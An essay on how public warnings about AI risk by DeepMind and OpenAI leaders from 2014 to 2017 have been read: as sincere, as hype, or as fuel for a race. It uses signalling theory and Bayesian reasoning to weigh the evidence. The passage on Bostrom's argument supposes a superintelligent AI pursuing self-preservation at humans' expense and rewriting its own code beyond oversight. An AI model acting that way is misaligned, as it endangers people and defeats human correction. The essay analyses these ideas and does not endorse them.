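# Sincere warning, hype or fuel for a race: how the AI risk statements of DeepMind's and OpenAI's leaders, 2014–2017, have been read

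## What did the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI say about AI risk between 2014 and 2017?

DeepMind and OpenAI build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Between 2014 and 2017, the people who founded and led them said publicly that advanced AI could be very dangerous. Two of them, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, called it probably the greatest threat to human survival. Most of the warnings came with a qualification, such as that the danger was decades away, and all of the speakers continued to build or fund the technology. People have argued ever since about whether the speakers believed what they said, what they stood to gain by saying it, and whether their companies brought the danger closer.

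The exact words matter here, because several of the best-known lines circulate in shortened or altered form.

### The labs and the speakers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis had previously designed video games and taken a doctorate in neuroscience, Legg was an AI researcher, and Suleyman headed the lab's applied work. They wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use the result to help solve everything else, as Hassabis put it in a lecture covered in *Will smart machines out-create us?* (Bell, 2015). Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Hassabis ran the lab until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). He is now DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

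OpenAI's founders announced it five years later, on 11 December 2015, as a non-profit research company with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches start-ups; he is now OpenAI's chief executive. Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and had put money into DeepMind before Google bought it. He later left OpenAI and in 2023 launched a competitor, xAI. Greg Brockman, the first chief technology officer, had held the same job at the payments company Stripe and is now OpenAI's president. Ilya Sutskever, the first research director, came from Google and was one of the three people behind AlexNet, the 2012 program that many experts regard as the start of the current AI boom. According to Fortune (2025), Musk recruited him in person. Sutskever has since left OpenAI.

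### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Hassabis liked to contrast it with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but had nothing in its code that would have helped it to play noughts and crosses. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future.

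Altman wrote about "superhuman machine intelligence", while Hassabis and the founders of OpenAI mostly talked about "human-level" AI. These different terms make some of their disagreements look larger than they were. Someone can believe both that superintelligence might kill everyone and that AGI is decades away. The two claims conflict only over timing, where the main question is how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence. Altman thought progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical".

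Much of the public argument in these years goes back to *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The New York Times (2018) credited the book with an "outsized" effect on the discussion and added that some would call the effect fear-mongering. Altman retold its central argument, that a superintelligent machine could threaten people without hating them, in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. For most goals, the machine could use resources that people are using now. Staying in existence would also help with nearly any goal, and people might get in the way of that. Altman compared this to washing one's hands, which kills bacteria without any ill will toward them.

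Musk and Altman both recommended the book. DeepMind's founders were worried before it came out. Legg had talked about human extinction in a 2011 interview.

### The statements in order

Musk warned about AI early and in strong terms. On 2 August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October an audience member asked him about AI at a conference for the centenary of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Live Science's *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'* reports that Musk said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, if he had to guess, and that he was increasingly inclined to want some regulatory oversight. He then added the well-known line "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." In the stories, he said, the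 man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure that he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out.

The next month, in a comment on Edge, a website where scientists and writers publish short essays, Musk wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" lay within five years, or "10 years at most". The comment soon disappeared from the site, but a forum post, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, preserves the text. Later reports overstated it as a forecast that robots might start killing people within five years. Musk also wrote that the leading AI companies recognised the danger but believed that they could "shape and control the digital superintelligences". As an investor in DeepMind he had some access to the company, and his comment is an early account of a confidence that Suleyman would express on stage in London seven months later.

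On 11 January 2015 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge drew attention to an open letter on AI research that all three founders of DeepMind had signed (CSER, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). Musk also signed it, as did Sutskever, who was still at Google. The letter was *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from new technology. Its text is mild. The signers asked for more research on making AI systems do "what we want them to do" and for attention to "potential pitfalls". The letter does not mention extinction, so a signature on it is weak evidence that the signer feared it.

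DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), set out their views more fully in *General Purpose Learning Machines*, their joint answer to Edge's annual question for 2015, which asked contributors what they thought about machines that think. They wrote that they had long argued for taking AI safety and ethics "very seriously", but they also complained of "doomsday images" in the media. To those who now predicted that human-level AI might be just around the corner, they replied, "It's not." They expected the remaining problems to take a generation of talented researchers to solve. They presented this delay as useful because it gave the field time to come to grips with "many subtle safety and ethical questions", but did not say what would happen if the field failed to do so.

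In 2015, some months before OpenAI existed, Altman opened a blog post with the claim that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He asked how people could survive the arrival of such a machine and answered, "It may not be possible." He wrote that the technology was "probably still somewhat far away" and that most people in the field felt it was many years off. But he added that nobody understood human intelligence well enough to judge the distance: "We could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away." He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger and then dismiss it as definitely very far off. He kept his policy proposals for a second post.

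Altman's most quoted line came in June 2015, in an on-stage interview at an Airbnb conference. According to Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, he said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but until then there would be "great companies". Readers have disagreed about how seriously to take the remark. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, took it seriously and was delighted, partly because Altman added that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, judged it "at least partially in jest". Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* has a looser wording, in which AI will "sort of" end the world, and treats the remark as an acknowledgement that AI brings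 both great benefits and great responsibility. The joke is clear in either version, but Altman had argued the same point at length and without jokes a few months earlier, so the humour does not show that he thought the danger unreal.

That same month Suleyman took nearly the opposite line at a Bloomberg conference on AI in London. He said of existential risk that "it's become a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and that it had overshadowed the whole debate. He described AI as "a hugely powerful tool that we control and that we direct", and compared it in this respect to washing machines and tractors. Business Insider reported in *Google: The artificial intelligence we're working on won't destroy humanity* that he also spent several minutes on slides of impending natural disasters, which he thought a better thing to worry about. He had put his name to the open letter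 and the Edge answer, and in London he still spoke of "core" safety issues, so he was not dismissing safety as a whole, only the idea that extinction was one of those issues.

Hassabis took a middle position. In September 2015, Kamal Ahmed of the BBC asked him about the fears of Musk and of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had said that AI could end mankind. In the BBC's report, *Google's Demis Hassabis*, he called these "valid concerns" that people should debate now, "decades before there's anything that's actually of any potential consequence". He found the *Terminator* films extremely unrealistic. He worried about "unintended things" that the builders might have missed, and he thought it much too early to regulate. In a public lecture at the British Museum on 4 November, he repeated that human-level AI was "many decades away" but that the debate should start now. When someone in the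 audience raised a cruder version of Hawking's fear, Hassabis replied that he had had a long talk with Hawking, who came away "quite reassured" about DeepMind's approach.

OpenAI's founding announcement followed five weeks later, under the names of Brockman, Sutskever and "the OpenAI team". It was partly an appeal to researchers, and its tone is even. They wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine "how much it could damage society if built or used incorrectly". AI had surprised people before, they wrote, so it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and they gave no assurance that it was decades away. When it did come within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for all above its own interest.

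In OpenAI's original announcement, the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the text with this wording on the day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. The copy now on the company's website (OpenAI, 2015) is still dated 11 December 2015, but the phrase ends at "as possible", so quotations taken from that page lack the original safety condition.

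In a launch interview, Altman spoke about a different danger, the concentration of power. Elektor's *OpenAI: Taming Superintelligence by Sharing It* quotes him as saying that AI should be "made freely available to everyone" and should not take the form of one entity "a million times more powerful than any human". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that he was still warning in August 2026 that a handful of companies or people might end up in control of AI.

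In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers and executives, including people from both camps, to Asilomar in California, where geneticists had met in 1975 to set limits on their own field. According to the institute's programme, Legg and Bostrom gave talks in the session on superintelligence, and Musk and Hassabis then sat on the same panel. The meeting produced 23 principles, far stronger than the 2015 letter, and GeekWire listed Musk and Hassabis among the signers. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) state that "catastrophic or existential risks" require planning and mitigation in proportion to their expected impact, and that teams developing AI should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards".

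Two months later Hassabis told an audience in Cambridge that he had rebuked Musk and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, for their remarks on AI. He said he did not find it helpful to have people who were incredible in their own domains "commenting on something they actually know very little about", and that fearfulness drove reasoned debate away. Yet International Business Times' *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, which relays an account in the London *Times*, reports that he also named as a danger a self-improving "seed" that would let an AI rewrite its own source code without human oversight, an idea that could have come from Bostrom's book. He was objecting to who spoke and how, and he and Musk were closer on what might go wrong than the rebuke suggests.

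### Four kinds of hedge

A hedged statement is a warning with a qualification that weakens it. These statements contain four kinds of hedge, and each weakens a different part of the warning.

The most common reassurance was that the danger is far off, as when Hassabis placed human-level AI "many decades away" in November 2015. This makes the danger less urgent but no smaller. It has also held up worst. In May 2026 Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that humanity had "little margin for error" over the next decade, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026). By August, less than eleven years after his 2015 estimate, he was calling AGI "close at hand", as *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) quotes him. That alone does not show that he was just soothing his listeners in 2015, since honest forecasters miss by as much, and Altman also thought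 at the time that such AI was probably some way off. Unlike Hassabis, though, Altman told his readers not to rely on the estimate.

Suleyman's "tool that we control" is the clearest example of the second kind of hedge, the claim that people can control the danger. If that claim is true, little of the warning remains. The blunter speakers disputed it directly. Musk's demon story is about a man who is sure of his control. Altman doubted the claim for a technical reason. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often reach the goals people set them "in unpredicted ways". Hassabis worried that the builders might have missed something, so his view here was closer to Altman's than to that of Suleyman, his own co-founder.

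In Cambridge, Hassabis complained that the loudest voices on AI risk were not experts. That is not an argument about AI, because Musk and Gates could know very little and still be right. A listener who accepted the complaint would learn only whom to ask about the danger. It was also awkward for DeepMind, because the chief researcher among its own founders had spoken of extinction years before Musk did.

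The last claim is that the benefits of AI are greater than the risks, or at least should come first. "The potential benefits of artificial intelligence will be vast," the founders of DeepMind wrote on Edge, before asking that the technology be "applied with care". They never weighed the benefits against the risks. Brockman and Sutskever were more careful, writing that the possible damage was as hard to imagine as the possible benefit. Altman hedged in the same way when he joked about "great companies".

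| Speaker and date | On the danger | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, October 2014 | Probably "our biggest existential threat" | Hardly any: "If I were to guess" |
| Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015 | Safety and ethics deserve serious thought | Benefits "vast"; human-level AI not around the corner |
| Altman, 2015 (blog post) | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | "somewhat far away", though nobody can be sure |
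| Suleyman, June 2015 | Existential risk is "a real distraction" | A tool "that we control" |
| Hassabis, September 2015 | "valid concerns" | Decades before anything of consequence |
| Brockman and Sutskever, December 2015 | Damage to society "hard to imagine" in scale | Benefits just as hard to fathom |
| Hassabis, March 2017 | AI that rewrites its own code | Famous outsiders "know very little" |

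The leaders differed in how they spoke about AI risk. Musk and Altman were blunt, Suleyman was dismissive, and Hassabis accepted the concern but treated it as a matter for later. Their tone partly matched their positions. Neither Musk nor Altman ran an AI lab when they made their starkest statements, whereas DeepMind's founders had a staff, a new owner and a public to reassure. With so few speakers this proves little, and temperament may explain as much. The gap later narrowed. Hassabis, Legg, Altman and Sutskever all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

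### How people have read the statements

The main readings concern different things (what the speakers believed, what they wanted, and what their actions led to), so more than one can be true.

The most charitable reading is that the speakers meant what they said, and hedged because a plainer warning would have damaged their credibility or alarmed the public. The hype reading is that talk of danger made the technology look powerful and so drew researchers, money and attention. Clancy (2017), in *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence*, had already asked whether Musk was truly frightened or "just putting on a show". A related charge, safety-washing, is that the labs used cautious language to gain goodwill that their conduct did not warrant. Those who suspect regulatory capture think the leaders wanted rules that suited their own companies. Some critics argue that, whatever these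 people believed or intended, they started the race they had warned about by founding rival labs.

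## How could one tell a sincere warning from a self-serving one?

When Altman wrote in a 2015 post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, he may have believed it. He may also have hoped to gain something by writing it. The post may have had effects he neither foresaw nor wanted, such as drawing a reader into building the technology. People who argue about the warnings often confuse belief, motive and effect. Someone who thinks the warnings helped OpenAI to hire may take this as proof that its founders were never afraid. Someone else may find a frightened private email and conclude that the founders had no selfish motive and bear no blame for the warnings' effects.

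The speakers in this table are invented.

| Speaker | Believes the warning? | Gives it for gain? | Speeds up a race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founder who fears AGI, says so to recruit researchers who fear it too, and alarms a rival into hiring faster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A founder who thinks the danger is nonsense but finds that investors like to hear of it, and whose company soon fails | No | Yes | No |
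| A professor with nothing to sell, whose frightening book inspires a reader to found a lab | Yes | No | Yes |

The founder who recruits frightened researchers is sincere, but is also selling something and has made the danger worse. A letter proving that the founder was afraid would not affect the charges of hype and racing.

The philosopher J. L. Austin similarly distinguished what people do in saying something, such as giving a warning, from what they bring about by saying it, such as panic or a rush of investment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), his distinctions now have "something like canonical status". Reading a warning more closely therefore cannot show what effects it had.

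Answering this requires evidence about causes. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the claim that talk of extinction drives hype and investment. As such talk spread, funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that the talk caused the growth. They thought a simpler explanation was that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, prompted both the investment and the worry. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the danger, but the explanation is convincing for the boom after ChatGPT. It can't account for 2014 to 2017, when no such product existed, and it leaves open whether a warning helped a small lab win over a single donor.

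### Cheap talk and costly signals

Founders' beliefs and motives are harder to determine because nobody can observe them directly. Economists have a well-developed theory of what a listener can learn from a speaker who knows more and might gain by lying, which is a similar problem.

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not it is true. It can still be informative, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* with the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people would hate it, Sally has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if she would want the demanding job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from what she says.

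Most real cases fall in between. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the classic model of these cases. The speaker gives only a rough indication of the truth, which is more informative the closer the speaker's interests are to the listener's.

An invented example shows why a rough statement can be informative when an exact one is not. Suppose that the danger of AI could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and that a lab leader who knows the level always wants the public to think it is 10 points higher. Exact figures are then useless, because the leader will add 10, so the public will subtract 10, so the leader will add 20, and so on. But suppose the leader can say only "low" or "high", and the public takes "low" to mean about 15 and "high" to mean about 65. If the danger is 20, the leader would like the public to believe 30. "Low"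 misses that by 15 points and "high" misses it by 35, so the leader says "low". The leader will say "low" whenever the danger is below 30 and "high" whenever it is above 30, which makes the public's guesses right on average. If the leader wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even these two words would be useless.

Vagueness is not in itself a sign of bad faith, and a warning from someone with a stake can still be informative. How informative it is depends on how large the stake is and whether it gives the speaker a reason to raise alarm or to avoid it. For a lab leader in 2015 neither is obvious, because a frightening statement might attract researchers but also bring unwelcome rules.

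A costly signal is an act that is expensive for anyone who doesn't hold the belief it expresses. The theory goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973), which uses education as its main case. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. Schooling costs the less productive workers twice as much, counting time and effort as well as money. Suppose a certificate costs them 1.5 and the others 0.75, and the employer pays 2 to people who have one and 1 to people who don't. A less productive worker ends up with 0.5 with the certificate and 1 without it, while a more productive worker ends up with 1.25 with it and 1 without it. Only the more productive workers get the certificate, so the employer can rely on it to identify them.

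If the certificate were equally hard for both kinds of worker to earn, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Similarly, a sacrifice is evidence that a lab leader is afraid only to the extent that an unafraid leader would have found it harder to make.

Sincere warnings are difficult to tell from self-serving ones in practice. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out a critical level of cybersecurity risk, and then paused some of its model work. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so delay could have been expensive. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom and thought the effort legitimate, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If he was right, a chief executive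 who feared only the loss of staff might have paused too.

According to a 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a public commitment can also be a costly signal if the speaker would lose money or reputation by backing down. Spence had set reputation aside because most job-seekers are in the market too rarely to build one. Altman and Hassabis have been talking to the same researchers, investors and officials for over a decade, so they have reputations to lose. But a claim that AI may one day threaten humanity is hard to disprove, so making it is much less risky than promising a specific amount by a specific date.

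### What each reading would lead one to expect

| Evidence | If the speaker was sincere but guarded | If the warning was mainly a means to something else |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | Fear at least as strong as in public, even towards people with nothing to offer | Fear mostly in messages to people it might win over |
| Money given up | Some profit or ownership refused for the sake of safety | Sacrifices only where they bring in more than they cost |
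| Promises that became expensive | Kept, or broken for reasons that make sense on safety grounds | Dropped once keeping them costs more than breaking them |
| Change of audience | The same belief, put more softly to people who might panic or scoff | Fear for audiences it attracts, reassurance for audiences it would put off |

The table has no column for the charge that the labs started a race, because that could be true whatever the founders thought or wanted. When a researcher takes a pay cut to join a lab, that sacrifice is evidence of the researcher's own beliefs and only indirectly of the founder's.

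Changes of tone are especially hard to interpret. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that racing to build superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, complain that AI executives write one thing on their blogs and tell lawmakers another. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* gives the example of Altman, who left the threat he had described in 2015 out of his 2023 testimony to Congress and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and economic effects. An executive protecting a company might do that, and so might a frightened person who expected senators to laugh. Altman also signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that year, which would be odd if he was trying to hide the subject from lawmakers.

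Public statements can be more credible than private ones, as Farrell and Gibbons (1989) show in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*. A company wants the agencies that rate its bonds to think it rich and its union to think it poor, so neither can believe what it tells them privately. When it addresses both at once, exaggerating in either direction would hurt it with one of them, so its claims can become credible. But a second audience can also make someone less honest, as a person writing a reference may be if the candidate is going to read it. A lab leader speaking in public to anxious researchers and hopeful investors was in something like the company's position. In a private note to one of those groups, the leader did not have to consider how the other would react.

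One can also ask whether a speaker's proposals are as drastic as the danger described. Shakeel Hashim applied this test to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI employees, in Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. In January 2026 Amodei warned of possible catastrophes from AI that he thought might be one or two years away, yet he wanted to start with transparency laws and add binding rules later. California had taken almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass even a transparency law. Hashim thought the mismatch made it "all too easy" to dismiss the warnings as hype, though he did not dismiss them himself. Hassabis does rather well on this test in 2015, since he thought AGI was decades away and also thought it too early to regulate, though consistent views can still be self-serving.

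Some evidence is equally consistent with sincerity and self-interest. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic called for international ways to slow AI development and, within about two weeks, filed papers to go public. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* offers a charitable reading, that the labs wanted limits that would also bind their competitors, and an uncharitable one, that such calls required nothing of the labs and the share sale was their real commitment. A sincere leader who thought that stopping alone would just hand the lead to someone else would have acted the same way as a cynic.

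### How far should one piece of evidence move a reader?

A reader can use Bayes' rule to estimate the odds that a speaker is sincere. They multiply their prior odds by the probability of the evidence if the speaker is sincere, divided by its probability if the speaker is not.

*new odds = old odds × P(evidence if sincere) ÷ P(evidence if insincere)*

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks a founder is as likely to be sincere as not, which means odds of 1 to 1. Then a letter turns up in which the founder tells a donor, as he has told the public, that AI may destroy humanity. The donor already fears this. A sincere founder would have a 90% chance of writing such a letter, and an insincere founder who wanted the donor's money would have a 75% chance. Dividing 0.9 by 0.75 gives 1.2, so the odds that the founder is sincere rise to 1.2 to 1, and the reader's confidence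 rises from 50% to about 55%.

Suppose the same sentence appeared instead in a diary that the founder expected nobody to read. Many frightened people never write their fears down, so the chance that a sincere founder would do so may be only 40%. An insincere founder would have little reason to, so the chance there is perhaps 4%. The ratio is 10, and confidence rises to about 91%. The diary entry is less likely than the letter whether or not the founder is sincere, but it is much stronger evidence because only the ratio counts. If the diary never mentioned the fear, the ratio would be 0.6 ÷ 0.96, and confidence would fall to about 38%.

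Nine more letters to the same donor would add very little evidence, since a founder who would write one for the money would write the rest. The reader's starting estimate also matters. A reader who began at 10% would reach only about 53% after the diary entry, which is one reason people can study the same documents and still disagree. Real emails and a real diary have since come out in court, and they raise the same questions about who was meant to read them. Even a diary is mainly evidence of what its author believed, and the same author could record both terror and a wish to be rich.

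### Does the position produce the talk?

A leader's state of mind may matter less than this discussion assumes. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) argues that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic talk as they do partly because of their companies' positions. In the sociology of science, an "imaginary" is a shared picture of a desirable future, which institutions perform in public and which makes some of them seem the natural ones to build it.

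Barkett compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about a thousand words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long. He finds four moves in both. Each author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous forecasts. Amodei, for instance, objects to AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts a doubled human lifespan. Both present AGI as the next step in human history rather than the result of particular firms' decisions. Both concede that there are risks but give the promised benefits far more weight. And neither mentions competitors, revenue or investors, which obscures the labs' commercial side while making them appear necessary to the future.

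Barkett argues that personality and public relations cannot fully explain why the leaders of these rival companies, which have different cultures and good reasons to sound different, write essays with the same structure. He says Amodei's slide into the grandiosity that Amodei himself had criticised is "not evidence of bad faith". The economist's view is that such essays are signals to investors and regulators. Barkett calls this incomplete because he thinks the essays not only serve the leaders' existing interests but also help to create the role of humanity's steward, in which the leaders then speak.

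Barkett admits that two texts are a narrow base and that he has no evidence of how readers received them. He has no comparable lab that talks differently, and he can't rule out imitation, coordination or shared market pressure as part of the cause. The two cases are also less independent than he needs them to be, because Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic.

The statements of 2015 offer a rough test of whether a leader's position shapes what he says about AI risk, and the result is mixed. Early that year, before he had a lab, Altman wrote that surviving superhuman AI might not be possible. By 2024 he was running OpenAI, and Barkett finds a single sentence in Altman's essay that year that concedes the risk in general terms. One would expect this change if his position shaped his statements, although much else changed in those nine years. But Suleyman and Hassabis held similar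 positions at the same company, and within about three months of each other one called existential risk a distraction and the other called the fears valid, so position evidently does not fully determine what a leader says.

### Benefit, motive and danger

A speaker who benefited from a warning did not necessarily give it for that reason. Spence noted that students can gain from an education without thinking of it as a signal. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), which criticises the field's use of ambiguous terms for gain, includes exploitation that is "either deliberate or merely foreseeable", so a founder could fit the description without having planned anything. If the benefit would have led a founder to give the warning whether or not he believed it, the warning is evidence of neither sincerity nor lying. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, and a reader who thought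 it 50% likely that he was sincere should still think so.

It is a worse mistake to judge whether AI is dangerous by the motives of the people who say it is. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that whether talk of danger is profitable has no bearing on whether the danger is real. They have their own argument to promote, but they also say they told Altman and Musk, before OpenAI existed, that founding it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Motives do matter to people who can't assess the technical arguments and have to rely on testimony. If such a reader decides that Altman's warning was a sales pitch, the sensible response is to ignore it and listen to people with nothing to sell, not to conclude that AI is safe.

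## Why would people who believed in the danger play it down?

A founder who feared AGI in 2015 and wanted to make it safe needed researchers to join the lab, its owner to keep funding it, and officials to take it seriously. A blunt warning might have put any of them off, so the founder could have called the danger distant and expected to do more good that way. This explanation fits DeepMind's founders better than it fits Musk or the Altman of early 2015, who hardly hedged.

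The best evidence for it comes from Shane Legg, who, before Google owned DeepMind, described both the fear and a reason for not spreading it. In 2011 he answered a questionnaire that a member of an online forum was emailing to AI experts. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI, if people built it badly, at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and thought nobody had a good estimate. Those percentages are a better guide to what he feared than the line International Business Times later quoted, that human extinction "will probably occur". The article left out the word "eventually" and his distinction between extinction within a year of such AI and within a million years.

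Legg thought awareness of the risk was too low, but he warned that raising it could be a "double edged sword", because large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. Anyone who believed this had a reason other than profit to speak calmly. Legg was also not excusing earlier reassurances, since he had given none when he wrote this. Still, he never said he would tone down his own statements, and in 2011 he plainly had not. After Google bought DeepMind, the interviewer wanted to ask whether his opinion of the risks had changed, but Legg declined a follow-up interview, replying that DeepMind was not doing any media.

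In 2011 Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In a joint answer for Edge in 2015, he, Hassabis and Suleyman predicted that the remaining problems would take a generation of researchers, which points to about 2040 and is well within his range. Their flat "It's not" to the optimists is harder to reconcile with the 10% chance he had recently given for 2018. The joint answer also does not mention extinction. Legg may have changed his mind by then, or his co-founders may have preferred milder wording.

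### Ridicule from colleagues

Many prominent people in the founders' own field thought the fear was silly. Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, had previously taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google. In an interview republished in February 2015 in Robohub's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He thought both might become real problems in hundreds of years, but saw no productive way to work on them yet.

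Splinter's *The case against killer robots* also gives Ng's technical argument in full. Translation programs had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people. He took this as a sign that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". Higginbotham (2016) reports in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng was still making the Mars comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016.

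Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, first tried to persuade Musk in private that he was wrong. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a dinner at Zuckerberg's house in Palo Alto on 19 November 2014, less than four weeks after Musk had talked of summoning the demon. Two of Facebook's leading AI researchers and two other executives joined them and also tried to change Musk's mind. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told them, according to Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI lab and was at the dinner. A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

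The quarrel later became public. After OpenAI's launch, Zuckerberg told the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* that machines would keep serving people "unless we really mess something up". The word "hysterical", often quoted as his description of Musk's fears in that interview, appears in Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* as the reporter's summary of his attitude. Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI* then put it in quotation marks as Zuckerberg's. His later criticism is better documented. In a live video in July 2017, he called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

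As late as March 2018, Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, told a conference in Palm Springs that the case for worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. At the same event, the roboticist Rodney Brooks said "This is something you have made up" to the writer Sam Harris, who feared that an arms race would leave too little time for safety.

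A lab leader who needed these researchers' respect had good reason to avoid sounding like Musk. Musk needed some of them for Tesla and still kept warning, but his reputation rested on cars and rockets. Being seen as a crank about AI would have hurt Hassabis professionally.

Hassabis thought about how warnings affected an audience. When he complained in March 2017 that Musk and Gates were driving reasoned debate away, he added that some of the people he had spoken to had since "moderated their comments", according to The Times (2017). He accepted that there were "valid worries", which he described as research questions about vulnerability and interpretability (how far people can understand what an AI system is doing). Two months earlier, he had sat on a nine-person panel at Asilomar, where everyone in the room already took the subject seriously. The panel members were asked in turn whether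 superintelligence was possible. Metz reports that they said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No" and got a knowing laugh.

Hassabis's statements on the two occasions don't contradict each other, though they may seem tailored to his listeners. A person can think superintelligence possible and also find the public fear of it overblown. In 2018 he told Metz that the views of both Musk and Zuckerberg were extreme.

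### The owner, the recruits and the rules

DeepMind also belonged to Google, which had a search engine and a reputation to protect. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. If he felt he had to leave, DeepMind's founders may have felt a similar pressure in 2015. But Hassabis and Legg signed the extinction statement in 2023 while still working for Google, so by then its ownership did not prevent them from giving a stark warning.

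There is less evidence that the founders kept quiet for fear of losing recruits. In their Edge answer they complained that some researchers had been "very skeptical" of DeepMind from the start, and their plans depended on hiring many more researchers. Warning recruits that their work might end in extinction would probably have deterred some, but it might also have attracted the minority who already shared the fear.

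Hassabis gave the BBC a fuller argument about regulation in 2015 than that it was "much too early". He said that embryology has "physical stuff" that a law can permit or forbid, but that nobody yet knew what to regulate in AI. He expected it to take about another decade of experiments to learn how to build machines' goals and which values to give them. If he believed that, he had reason to fear that a frightened parliament would write bad rules. He did not say that this was why he spoke calmly, and a company that only wanted to avoid regulation could have used the same argument.

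### Suleyman's two explanations

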